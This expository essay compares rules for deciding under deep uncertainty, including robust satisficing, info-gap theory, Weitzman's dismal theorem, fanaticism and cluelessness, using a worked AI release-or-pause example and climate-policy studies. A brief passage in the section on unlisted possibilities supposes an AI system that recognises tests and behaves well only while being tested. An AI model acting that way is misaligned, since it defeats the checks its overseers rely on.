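Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for choosing without probabilities treats every state as equally likely and picks the policy with the highest expected value. The expected values are 53.3 for release, 61.7 for staged release and 40 for the long pause.

Operations researchers later developed a measure of robustness closely related to this rule. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, worried that an investment plan that looks best on current knowledge may turn out badly years later. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta defined the robustness of a first step as the share of acceptable long-run plans that it leaves open. If a company has ten acceptable plans and buying a certain site rules out four of them, the purchase has a robustness of 0.6. The three researchers noted that choosing by this measure is the same as using Laplace's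 rule with a utility of 1 for every acceptable outcome and 0 for all others.

Counting states in Robust Decision Making (RDM) works the same way. Someone who thought the three states equally likely and cared only about reaching 50 points would assign an expected utility of 1 to staged release, 2/3 to release and 1/3 to the pause. This ranks the options in the same order as the count.

In 1966, Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, which considers every assignment of probabilities to the states, gives each assignment equal weight, and chooses the option that is best under the largest share of them. Starr thought Laplace's rule was too sensitive to the one assignment it uses. But the equal weights in his own rule are a second-order probability distribution, meaning a distribution over distributions. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, Lempert has presented robust satisficing as inspired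 by Starr's criterion, so supporters of robust satisficing have to explain whether they still rely on those weights.

### Savage's objection and a reply

Savage considered using second-order probabilities to express how sure people are of their probabilities, but gave up the idea because of an argument he credited to Max Woodbury. If a person has a probability distribution over the possible probabilities of an event, the average of that distribution is their probability of the event. For instance, a strategist who wants to avoid naming a probability p might give equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 1. The average is 0.5, so they have named a probability after all and could use it to maximise expected value. Savage added that second-order probabilities seem to require third-order ones, and so on without end.

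Bayesian statisticians now commonly use hierarchical models, as Pawitan and Lee observe, but these too produce a single probability for each event. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) concludes that probabilities of probabilities add nothing, because the model that supplies a probability already contains the information about that probability's accuracy.

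One reply is that no member of a credal set is the single correct distribution. Woodbury's averaging makes sense if exactly one member is correct and the strategist does not know which. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes that case from one in which the evidence supports no single distribution, so every member of the set is permissible for calculating expected values. Levi adds that people may refuse to name a number out of "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, also argues for indeterminate beliefs.

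The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each probability distribution is one member's opinion. On this view, if 60% of the distributions favour a policy, then 60% of the committee supports it, but that does not make the policy 60% likely to be right.

Mogensen and Thorstad are "interested if not wholly persuaded" by this reply. They suspect that people may find measuring the set appealing only because they tacitly treat the measure as a probability. They also observe that writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. Levi himself accepts any option that is best under at least one permissible distribution, then uses other tests to choose among those options. Because this rule doesn't measure the set, his account gives no reason to use a measure, though it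 does explain how one could fail to be a probability.

The reply does not work for sets of states. Exactly one of the strategist's three states will turn out to be actual, so equal weights on them act as probabilities. This is the more serious problem for RDM, because its users usually count futures rather than distributions.

The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the states. With a minimum of 60, release is acceptable in two of the three states and the pause in one. Suppose the analyst splits "alignment hard" into three states, each with a different reason why it is hard, and keeps the same values. The pause is now acceptable in three of the five states and release in two, so the strategist switches to the pause because the analyst described one possibility in more detail. A Bayesian would divide the original probability of 0.1 among the three new states, and the expected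 values would not change.

RDM analysts can avoid much of this problem by not using the count to choose a plan. If they use the simulations only to find a plan's weaknesses, any probabilities they add later will be explicit. The objection therefore applies much less to the search for weaknesses than to robust satisficing as a rule for choosing.

### Two ways to weight the range equally

Even a strategist who accepts the committee comparison has to decide how many votes each part of the range gets. One option is to give every value of p equal weight. But suppose alignment is hard only if training gives a system the wrong goals and testing misses them. If these two failures are independent and have the same unknown probability, p is the square of that probability. It would then be just as natural to give equal weight to every value of the square root of p.

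Savage described a similar puzzle about an urn with two balls, each black or white. If one treats "two white", "two black" and "one of each" as equally likely, the probability of one of each is 1/3. If one instead distinguishes the first ball from the second and treats the four possible colour combinations as equally likely, the probability is 1/2. He declined to choose between the two answers.

Keeping the 7:2 split between the other two states, the two weightings give these shares of the range:

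| Test and weighting | Release | Staged release | Long pause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best policy, equal weight on p | 24% | 48% | 27% |
| Best policy, equal weight on √p | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Expected value at least 60, equal weight on p | 34% | 73% | 27% |
| Expected value at least 60, equal weight on √p | 58% | 85% | 15% |

The domain criterion, applied to this range, switches from staged release to release when the weighting changes. Robust satisficing chooses staged release under both weightings, but it need not be this stable in other cases. In this example, staged release is good enough wherever release is, so no weighting could put release ahead.

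Without staged release, the weighting matters for robust satisficing too. Suppose the strategist must choose between release and the pause, and requires an expected value of only 50. If all values of p get equal weight, the pause meets this requirement across 55% of the range and release across 45%. If all values of √p get equal weight instead, the shares are 33% for the pause and 67% for release. A strategist should therefore check whether one policy meets the requirement wherever the other does. If so, the strategist can compare them without choosing weights. Otherwise, the strategist needs a reason for the chosen weights, just as a Bayesian needs a reason for a prior.

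### Why "good enough" instead of "best"?

Starr's criterion shows that someone can care about robustness and still look for the best option. Simon's satisficers save effort by stopping at the first acceptable option, but that does not explain why a strategist who already has all three policies to compare should settle for "good enough".

Mogensen and Thorstad look for a better reason in the theory of voting. If we treat each distribution in the credal set as a voter, the domain criterion is plurality voting, in which everyone votes for their favourite, and robust satisficing is approval voting, in which everyone votes for all the candidates they find acceptable.

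Under plurality voting, similar options can split the vote. In one example, 60% of voters prefer a combination of a carbon tax and subsidies, while 40% prefer the tax alone. If the ballot offers two slightly different combinations and their supporters divide evenly, the tax alone wins with 40% of the vote, against 30% for each combination.

The same thing can happen to the three policies. Suppose the strategist adds a slower version of staged release that scores one point more than the original if alignment is hard and one point less in each of the other states. If every value of p gets equal weight, the pause now wins. It is best over 26.4% of the range, compared with 25.6% for the original staged release, 24.4% for release and 23.6% for the slower version. Yet in a direct comparison, either version of staged release would beat the pause over more than 70% of the range. Approval voting avoids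 this problem. With a minimum of 60, the original is acceptable over 73% of the range and the slower version over 76%, while the pause is still acceptable over only 27%.

Vote-splitting matters here because a strategist can divide any policy into as many versions as they like. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that to avoid it, the standard for "acceptable" must not depend on which other options are available, so they reject the usual practice in RDM of defining acceptability by regret. Suppose the strategist accepts a regret of up to 20, and staged release meets that standard in all three states while release meets it in two. Somebody then proposes a fourth policy worth 80 if alignment is hard and 0 otherwise. Staged release now falls 25 points short of the best policy if alignment is hard, so it is acceptable in only two states and ties with release, although the new policy is itself acceptable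 in only one.

Lempert and colleagues defend using regret because decision-makers do not want their choices to look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight than the danger of vote-splitting. They add that a catastrophe is bad by a fixed standard. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even after learning that nothing could have prevented it.

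A fixed minimum ignores how far an option falls short. If the strategist requires 75 points, all three policies fail when alignment is hard, and the pause's 70 points count no more than release's 0. Comparing the policies by regret would at least distinguish between those two scores.

Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting may be better than plurality voting without being the best method, and they regard this as the strongest obstacle to their defence of satisficing. One alternative is to compare the policies in pairs. Staged release beats release over 76% of the range with equal weight on p, and over 51% with equal weight on √p. It beats the pause over 73% and 85% respectively. Majority voting between pairs therefore chooses staged release under both weightings, without a minimum score. This method still requires a measure of the range, so the voting argument still has to justify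 one.

### Rules of thumb for institutions

In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, David Thorstad distinguishes the standard that makes a decision right from the procedure people use to reach it. Maximising expected utility might be the right standard even if calculating it is often a poor procedure. He compares this to family life, where somebody who acts out of love will usually do more good than somebody who calculates the benefit of each kindness.

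Thorstad argues that RDM, info-gap theory and scenario planning are heuristics (rules of thumb). People who use them ignore some information and draw only some of the conclusions that the rest would support. Info-gap analysts, for example, ignore how badly a plan would do beyond the error it can tolerate. Unlike a formal decision rule, these methods also include guidance on how to build a model and look for new options. He thinks they suit institutions because institutions deliberate in groups, face high stakes and have the resources for complicated modelling.

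His reasons for not simply maximising expected utility are mostly practical. Building a good enough Bayesian model under deep uncertainty would cost more than most institutions can afford, and reputable consultants often refuse to try. A more detailed model can also make worse predictions if its builders fit it too closely to sparse data.

This reading makes the hidden-probability objection less damaging. A rule of thumb can give every simulated future equal weight as a rough simplification, and people can judge it by how well it works. But defending the rule this way requires evidence that it works. In their joint paper, Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are new and the policies they guide will take decades or longer to play out, so nobody has seen the long-run results. Existing studies of RDM examine how decision-makers use and perceive it today. There is evidence that traditional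 methods have failed under deep uncertainty, but it does not show which replacement is better.

Mogensen and Thorstad also consider whether knowledge of human psychology could show which kind of method ought to work. They argue that if people knew what produces good results over such long periods, they would not be so uncertain. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing must rest mainly on whether it seems reasonable in principle, though they leave room for indirect evidence.

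The missing track record is also a problem for expected-value calculations about the distant future, but their defenders can appeal to Savage's axioms. Thorstad defends robust methods as procedures that work, so on his reading they have no comparable support. For AI policy, some evidence could come sooner. A company that releases a system in stages can learn within months whether its tests caught the failures that users later found. It cannot learn in the same way how well a method prevents catastrophes, because a long period without a catastrophe may be due to luck.

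## Extreme losses and possibilities nobody has listed

In the three-policy example, a catastrophe scores 0, only 55 points below staged release when alignment is hard. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction would score it much lower. If release is worth −1,000 when alignment is hard, staged release has the higher expected value once the probability of hard alignment reaches 1.7%, instead of 24%. If release is worth −100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.018%.

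A strategist who keeps the estimate of 10% now has an easy choice, because 10% is far above either threshold. But a strategist who thinks hard alignment very unlikely would have to know that its probability is below one in 5,600 before choosing release, and no evidence about AI is that precise. The choice is harder still if the cautious policies also carry some risk. Suppose staged release has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in the same catastrophe and the long pause has a one-in-2,000 chance. With the catastrophe valued at −100,000, those risks lower the policies' expected values by about 100 and 50 points, which makes the pause the better choice. If both risks were one in 1,000, staged release would be better, so the decision depends on a factor of two in probabilities that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten.

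Counting acceptable states has the opposite fault, because it ignores how far an outcome falls below the minimum. If the minimum is 60 points, release scores better on this count whether the catastrophe is worth 0 or −100,000.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme outcomes can dominate an expected-utility calculation even after much evidence has come in. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. That unit is worth more if the future is poorer. With a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), it is worth four times as much if consumption halves and 10,000 times as much if consumption falls to 1% of today's level.

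The average therefore depends on how likely very low consumption is. Suppose long-run growth follows a bell curve, but economists must infer its width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible widths produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probabilities of extreme results shrink more slowly than exponentially. The probability of a result at least six units below the middle is about one in a billion on a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, but about one in 15,000 on a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. As the possible collapse gets deeper, the value of the extra unit rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite for any finite number of observations.

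Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he ties to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. Under his dismal theorem, the value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as this payment does. In practice, the answer depends on the minimum the analyst chooses. A one-in-10,000 chance of consumption falling to 1% of today's level adds 1 to the average, while the same chance of a fall to 0.1% adds 100.

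The theorem requires that people stay averse to risk however poor they become, and that nobody knows a firm limit on the possible losses. People's prior beliefs also must not rule out very wide curves too quickly. Weitzman thought climate change met these conditions. He assumed a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The tail also matters a lot under less extreme assumptions. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels "extremely unlikely", with a probability of at most 5%. He adds that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are just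 as unlikely.

Weitzman suggested that expected utility already explains why people fear a poorly understood risk more than a well-measured one, so economists may not need to assume a separate aversion to ambiguity. He did not conclude that people should abandon expected utility.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that few situations meet the theorem's conditions, and he developed the reply in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Fat tails alone do not make the average infinite. If the probability density of a very low consumption level c shrinks in proportion to c^k, the average is finite when k + 1 is greater than the coefficient of risk aversion. Nordhaus estimated k at between about 2.3 and 4.5, using falls in output per person in 188 countries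 between 1950 and 2007 and a second set of economic disasters. Even with the lowest estimate, risk aversion would have to be above 3.3 for the average to be infinite, and Weitzman had used 2. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a record of national wars and slumps contains no global collapse.

Nordhaus also objected to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad. With such a function, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10²⁰. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that Nordhaus used the same kind of function in all his own modelling. If the function is unreliable at the extremes, Nordhaus's moderate recommendations also depend on an assumption he does not trust.

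Nordhaus's most useful point for a strategist is that the theorem contains no policies. A catastrophe matters to the choice between policies only if that choice makes it more or less likely. If no available policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes have no bearing on which policy is best. Similarly, if a rival would cause the same catastrophe whatever the strategist did, the loss would lower every policy's expected value equally and would not change their ranking.

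Nordhaus showed that an infinite expected loss is far from inevitable, but not that analysts can safely ignore the tail. By the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he had concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. (Economists who include human extinction in models of AI also have to decide how bad it would be.)

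### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

A similar problem arises even when the probabilities are known exactly. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 0.999 chance of ten happy years, then a 0.999² chance of a hundred, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%. After accepting 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of the prize, and dies that night.

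Anyone who ranks such gambles must therefore accept one of three uncomfortable positions. They can be reckless and take every exchange. They can be timid and at some point refuse a tiny extra risk, however large the prize. Or they can call every exchange an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. The same problem arises with losses. If a catastrophe can be arbitrarily bad, any probability of it, however small, can outweigh everything else in the strategist's table.

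*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is always better than a modest certain one. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria or on research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

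One way to avoid fanaticism is to put upper and lower limits on utility. Savage's axioms already imply such limits, so someone who accepts the axioms cannot be a fanatic about utility. But Beckstead and Thomas describe problems near both limits. Near the upper limit, further good hardly counts, so how much a person should care about helping others now could depend on how well life went in distant galaxies long ago. Near the lower limit, further harm hardly counts. If the scale ends at −1,000 and a catastrophe is already worth −990, making it a thousand times larger can subtract at most ten more points, and people would gamble recklessly to escape the catastrophe. A limit also doesn't solve the strategist's practical problem, because moving the lower limit from −1,000 to −100,000 would lower the threshold for choosing staged release from 1.7% to 0.02%.

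Another way is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. The result then depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the strategist ignores anything less likely than one in 1,000, and catastrophe could happen in 100 separate ways, each with a probability of one in 2,000. The strategist would then ignore a total risk of 5%. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by adding up the outcomes at each extreme and ignoring only the most extreme part of the distribution. But any cut-off makes a tiny change in probability enormously important. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* adds that people who ignore small probabilities need a way to pick out the problematic ones, and that any such method will lead either to fanatical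 choices of its own or to circular preferences.

Accepting fanaticism has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person who also accepts some weak principles must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the more plausible ways of rejecting fanaticism avoid some of the objections, and that fanatics face the remaining ones as well. The dispute matters less for AI than it may seem, because a strategist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, or even 1%, is relying on a probability too large for any sensible cut-off to exclude.

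### When every policy can end in catastrophe

Maximin gave a clear answer in the original table because only release could end in catastrophe. A more realistic table would give every policy some way to fail:

| Policy | Alignment easy | Hard, tests catch it | Hard, tests miss it | Careful rival first | Reckless rival first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Staged release | 80 | 55 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
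| Long pause | 40 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 |

The worst outcome is now 0 for all three policies, so maximin cannot rank them. An AI agent that planned for the worst case would also be unable to choose between actions if, according to its model, every action could end in disaster.

Minimax regret still ranks the policies. The largest regret is 70 for release, 70 for staged release and 60 for the pause, so the strategist would choose the pause. If catastrophe is worth −100,000 instead of 0, the largest regrets become 100,070, 100,070 and 100,030, and the choice would depend on a difference of 40 points in 100,000. If the strategist instead requires a minimum of 50 points, staged release is acceptable in three states and each of the others in two, which favors staged release. But this count gives a reckless rival and an easy alignment problem equal weight, however likely each is.

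The usual remedy is to consider only plausible states. If the strategist decides that tests are too good to miss a serious fault and removes that column, the worst outcome for staged release rises to 20 and staged release becomes the maximin choice. If they decide instead that no rival would be reckless, the worst outcome for the pause rises to 10 and the pause becomes the maximin choice. Either way, the strategist has judged a state too unlikely to worry about, and so is relying on likelihood again without stating a probability. This need not be a mistake, since people can often agree that something is far-fetched without agreeing on a number. But the strategist should defend the limit on which states count as plausible as carefully as a Bayesian defends a prior, because that limit determines which option maximin recommends.

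Companies' risk managers do something similar. They have largely stopped estimating likelihoods since the 2008 financial crisis, according to *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They assume that any risk on their list could happen, then compare how much damage each would do and how exposed the company is to it. They also describe the worst case that would remain after precautions, so that managers can see what damage they are accepting. This works well for finding weak points, but somebody still has to decide which risks to list and when further precautions cost too much.

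### Possibilities missing from the list

Unawareness is harder to deal with, because a state nobody has listed has no column to remove or keep. Richard Bradley's conservative approach to a newly discovered possibility is to give it some probability while keeping the ratios between the old probabilities. If the new state gets 0.1, the strategist's 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.63, 0.09 and 0.18.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can also change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose the strategist thought alignment was easy mainly because of good test results, and had never considered that an AI system might recognise tests and behave well only while taking them. Once the strategist sees this possibility, those results are weaker evidence, and the ratio of "easy" to "hard" should fall from 7:1. Steele and Stefánsson seem right about such cases, which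 matter most here. These cases are also a problem for the catch-all hypothesis, since reserving 10% for "something else" doesn't prepare the strategist for a discovery that changes how the other 90% should be divided.

Supporters of robust methods could argue that a policy that does acceptably in every known scenario is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument and compare it to work by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, but are unsure whether they would endorse it. The argument is plausible when a policy is robust for general reasons. For example, a company that can withdraw its system within an hour is better prepared for many kinds of trouble, including kinds it has not imagined. The argument is weaker when a policy is robust because its designers fitted it to the scenarios they listed. Staged release does well in the original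 table because the checks between stages work, but a system that recognises tests would defeat those checks.

Someone who maximises expected value can also use the argument, by giving robust policies a higher value in the catch-all case. The two sides then disagree about how much past surprises have favoured robust plans, which is partly a question of evidence.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think that people have no idea which action is best because actions have distant and unforeseen effects. Helping a stranger across the road changes whom they meet later and, eventually, which people are born. Hilary Greaves argues that people need not worry about such effects if they have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. She worries more about what she calls complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no way to weigh them.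 For example, a long pause in AI development might give safety researchers time to find better methods, but it might also let a less careful developer take the lead and have influence that lasts for centuries.

Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines this worry with credal sets and the maximality rule. He argues that if people's credences about long-run effects are suitably imprecise, the rule may not even require a donor to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants the wishes of sick children. DiGiovanni's recent work extends the argument to unawareness. People have not thought of many of the ways their actions could affect the distant future, so he doubts they can estimate the total effect precisely enough to say which action is better.

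Even modest long-run effects can produce this result for the three policies. On the best estimate, release is worth 82, staged release 71.5 and the pause 37. Suppose long-run effects could independently add or subtract up to 50 points for release and the pause, and up to 35 for staged release. Release could then be worth anything from 32 to 132, staged release from 36.5 to 106.5, and the pause from −13 to 87. Each policy beats each of the others under some combination, so the maximality rule permits all three. Maxmin selects staged release because its minimum of 36.5 is the highest. But if staged release had the same 50-point range as the others, its minimum would be 21.5 and maxmin would select release. Maxmin's choice therefore depends on which policy has the wider range of unknown effects, which nobody can measure.

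*How to think about an uncertain future* calls cluelessness a "non-problem" that results from using expected-value calculations where they do not belong. That seems too quick, because the difficulty remains under alternatives to maximising a single expected value. Maximality permits every option here, and maxmin's answer depends on how wide a range we guess. Robust Decision Making would have the same difficulty if its simulations included long-run effects, since every policy would succeed in some futures and fail in others for reasons nobody can assess. Analysts avoid this by ending their simulations after a few decades. A strategist can do the same, but should then say whether the later effects are unimportant or merely impossible to predict, because only the first is a reason to think the chosen policy is best overall.

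## Where the methods were compared on climate, water and defence plans

Several research teams have run two or more methods on the same problem to see whether choosing a robust method over expected value changes the resulting plan. Many chose climate policy, where economists already have models that calculate costs, temperatures and damage over a century or more from a schedule of emissions cuts.

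### Emissions cuts near an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared maximising expected utility with the precautionary principle and with robust approaches on a simpler problem, a lake that abruptly turns eutrophic (choked with algae) if pollution passes an unknown level. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, summarise the result as showing that robust strategies were preferable when the harm could be catastrophic and decision-makers had enough options to find a robust one. A town that can only pollute freely or close its factories, for example, may have no plan that does fairly well wherever the threshold lies.

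McInerney and colleagues then asked the same question about climate policy, using DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, with an added threshold. If greenhouse gases pass it, the ocean circulation that carries warm water into the North Atlantic may shut down permanently. Four inputs were uncertain: how strongly the planet warms, how fast the economy becomes less dependent on carbon, how much damage a shutdown would do, and whether the circulation responds to warming at all. They used eleven values for each of the first three and two for the last, which gave 11 × 11 × 11 × 2 = 2,662 futures, and treated these as equally likely.

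They used these futures to compare expected utility with two rules from finance. One of them, called "limited degree of confidence", scores a plan as follows:

score = β × (average utility over all futures) + (1 − β) × (average utility over the worst 1% of futures)

β measures how much the planner trusts the probabilities. With β at 1, the rule maximises expected utility, and with β at 0, it considers only the worst 1%. The other rule, "safety first", maximises expected utility among the plans whose worst 1% averages at least a set minimum.

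The recommended emissions cuts depended heavily on the decision rule. A planner who maximises expected utility cuts emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. One who looks only at the worst 1% of cases cuts them by more than 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100.

This extra caution reduced average utility by a fairly small amount. McInerney and colleagues rescaled utility so that 0 and 100 are the worst and best results if nobody cuts emissions. On this scale, moving from the least cautious rule to the most cautious lowers average utility by about three points and raises the average of the worst 1% of results by more than ten. Much of the loss comes in the last steps toward the most cautious rule, which improve the worst cases only slightly, so a planner could reasonably stop before them.

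The two finance rules gave practically the same plans. A β of 0.8 produced almost the same cuts as a suitably chosen minimum under safety first. In this problem, the weight the planner gave to the worst cases mattered much more than the choice of cautious rule.

With β at 0.8, the worst 1% of futures carry about 21% of the weight in the score (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2), so the planner values each plan as if those futures were about twenty times as likely as in the model. Among the three AI policies, the strategist would switch from release to staged release once β fell below about 0.83. A planner can use such a weight without believing the higher probability, but should be able to justify the extra weight on bad futures.

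McInerney and colleagues also asked how valuable it would be to learn in 2075 whether the circulation is sensitive to warming. Learning this hardly changes the plan of someone who maximises expected utility, because the threshold has little effect on that plan anyway. It also hardly changes the plan of someone who focuses on the very worst futures, because those come from strong warming, which requires deep emissions cuts whatever the circulation does. A planner between these extremes cuts emissions much more after 2075 if the circulation proves sensitive and less if it does not. Research on the threshold is therefore most valuable to people who are moderately cautious.

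None of this shows which rule is right. The expected-utility plan does best if the planet warms only weakly and worst if it warms strongly. McInerney and colleagues say that analysts should describe such trade-offs and leave the value judgement to others.

### Info-gap theory against Robust Decision Making

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap theory and Robust Decision Making (RDM) to a climate problem with the same kind of threshold. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, a draft of the paper compared four strategies in 2,662 futures, using the model that McInerney and colleagues had built.

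Hall and colleagues identify three differences between the methods. One is that info-gap analysts set a requirement before they test any plan, while RDM analysts start with the simulations.

The methods also differ in how they treat gains and losses. An RDM analyst who uses regret counts a missed gain the same as a loss, so if alignment is easy, staged release's score of 80 points counts as a shortfall of 20 from the best option. An info-gap analyst who requires 60 points accepts 80, and separately uses the opportuneness function to consider the chance of doing better.

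The third difference is that info-gap analysts can include imprecise probabilities in the analysis from the start, whereas RDM analysts usually leave probabilities until the end.

The draft also stated that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs for people to judge. Sniedovich, who wrote the review, objects that Ben-Haim does tell users to rank options by robustness. Sniedovich adds that with so few futures, the analysts could have checked every strategy in every future. That would have produced 10,648 results, which would fit in a spreadsheet. His point is a good one for a problem this small, and it helps to explain why the two methods mostly agreed, since analysts who look at the same results for the same four strategies have limited room to disagree.

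### A hundred climate models

The largest and most recent of these comparisons is *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026). It uses 100 models, built by combining parts from published research: five scenarios for population and economic growth, two climate models, two assumptions about when people can start removing more carbon dioxide than they emit, and five ways of estimating the damage from warming.

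For each of 100 models, an algorithm found the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare. Rennels and colleagues tested each of the resulting policies in all 100 models, then used minimax regret to choose among them.

The chosen policy reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, earlier than about 80% of the candidates. Across the 100 models, its peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of policy and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C. Each of these temperatures is an average over the uncertain numbers inside a model, so peak warming could exceed 2.6°C even under the robust policy.

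Minimax regret favours fast emissions cuts because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than would have been best causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth, so that each year's loss carries over into later years.

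Some of this imbalance may come from the choice of models. Rennels and colleagues used five quite different estimates of damage, but took both of their assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions from the same version of DICE. They acknowledge that few suitable cost models exist. If the set contains futures with terrible damage but none with terribly expensive cuts, cutting too much can never look as bad as cutting too little. Minimax regret is especially sensitive to such a gap because a single extreme model can decide the result.

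### Why averaging gave two different dates

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that maximises expected welfare when all 100 models get equal weight. That policy reaches full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy. They conclude that a regret-averse planner should cut emissions faster than one who maximises expected welfare.

Another of their results makes this hard to accept as it stands. When they chose the candidate with the smallest mean regret instead of the smallest maximum regret, it also decarbonised in 2050. But with equal weights, minimising mean regret is the same as maximising mean welfare:

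mean regret of a policy = (average of the best welfare in each model) − (average welfare of the policy)

The average of the best available values is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest mean regret must have the highest mean welfare. For the three AI policies, that average is 76.7. Subtracting each policy's equal-weight average (53.3 for release, 61.7 for staged release and 40 for the pause) gives mean regrets of 23.3, 15 and 36.7, which rank the policies in the same order as mean welfare does.

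So one calculation of the highest average welfare gives 2050 and another gives a date nearly thirty years later. The dates differ because the calculations considered different sets of policies. Rennels and colleagues chose the policy with the lowest mean regret from 100 candidates, whereas the expected-welfare policy came from a separate search over all feasible paths and was not one of those candidates. The weights and units don't explain the gap, since both calculations give each model a weight of 1/100 and Rennels and colleagues measure regret as a difference in welfare.

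Every candidate on the menu was the best policy for one particular model, so a compromise that is second-best in every model would not appear there. Staged release is such a compromise. Release is best if alignment is easy or a rival moves first, and the pause is best if alignment is hard, so a menu built this way would contain only those two. A strategist who maximised the equal-weight average would then choose release, and one who used minimax regret would choose the pause. If staged release were added to the menu, both would choose it.

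If the separate search worked properly and used the same limits on how fast emissions can fall, it must have found a path with average welfare at least as high as the 2050 candidate's. Rennels and colleagues do not report the difference. If it is tiny, choosing one path over the other would barely change average welfare, despite the gap of almost thirty years.

The difference in decarbonisation dates mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of the menu, so a fair comparison would use the same menu for both rules. On the menu of 100 candidates, equal-weight expected welfare and minimax regret lead to nearly the same cuts until 2050. After that, the minimax-regret policy quickly starts removing more carbon than people emit, while the expected-welfare policy does so only several decades later. The study therefore shows that regret aversion leads to stricter policy, but mainly after 2050.

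### How planners find their options

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, directly studied the effect of the menu of plans. They compared three versions of RDM that use an algorithm to propose them. The first searches for good plans in a single reference future, then tests them in many others. The second repeats the search in several futures where the first plans failed. The third searches from the start for plans that do well across a set of futures.

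Bartholomew and Kwakkel tried all three methods on a version of the lake problem. They used three forms of the problem, in which the town fixes its pollution for every year in advance, follows a rule that sets the amount for the next ten years, or applies a rule every year. The more the search accounted for robustness, the more robust the plans were in the final test, but the worse they did in any single reference future. Rules that let the town adapt made its plans more robust but didn't reduce this trade-off. Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend the second method as a practical compromise, because it needs a reasonable amount of computing.

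They also warn that a plan which is optimal in one future is unlikely to be very robust across many. This is another reason to be careful with a set of options like the one Rennels and colleagues used. In AI policy, if one adviser writes the best plan for easy alignment and another writes the best plan for hard alignment, perhaps nobody will write the plan that a robust method would pick.

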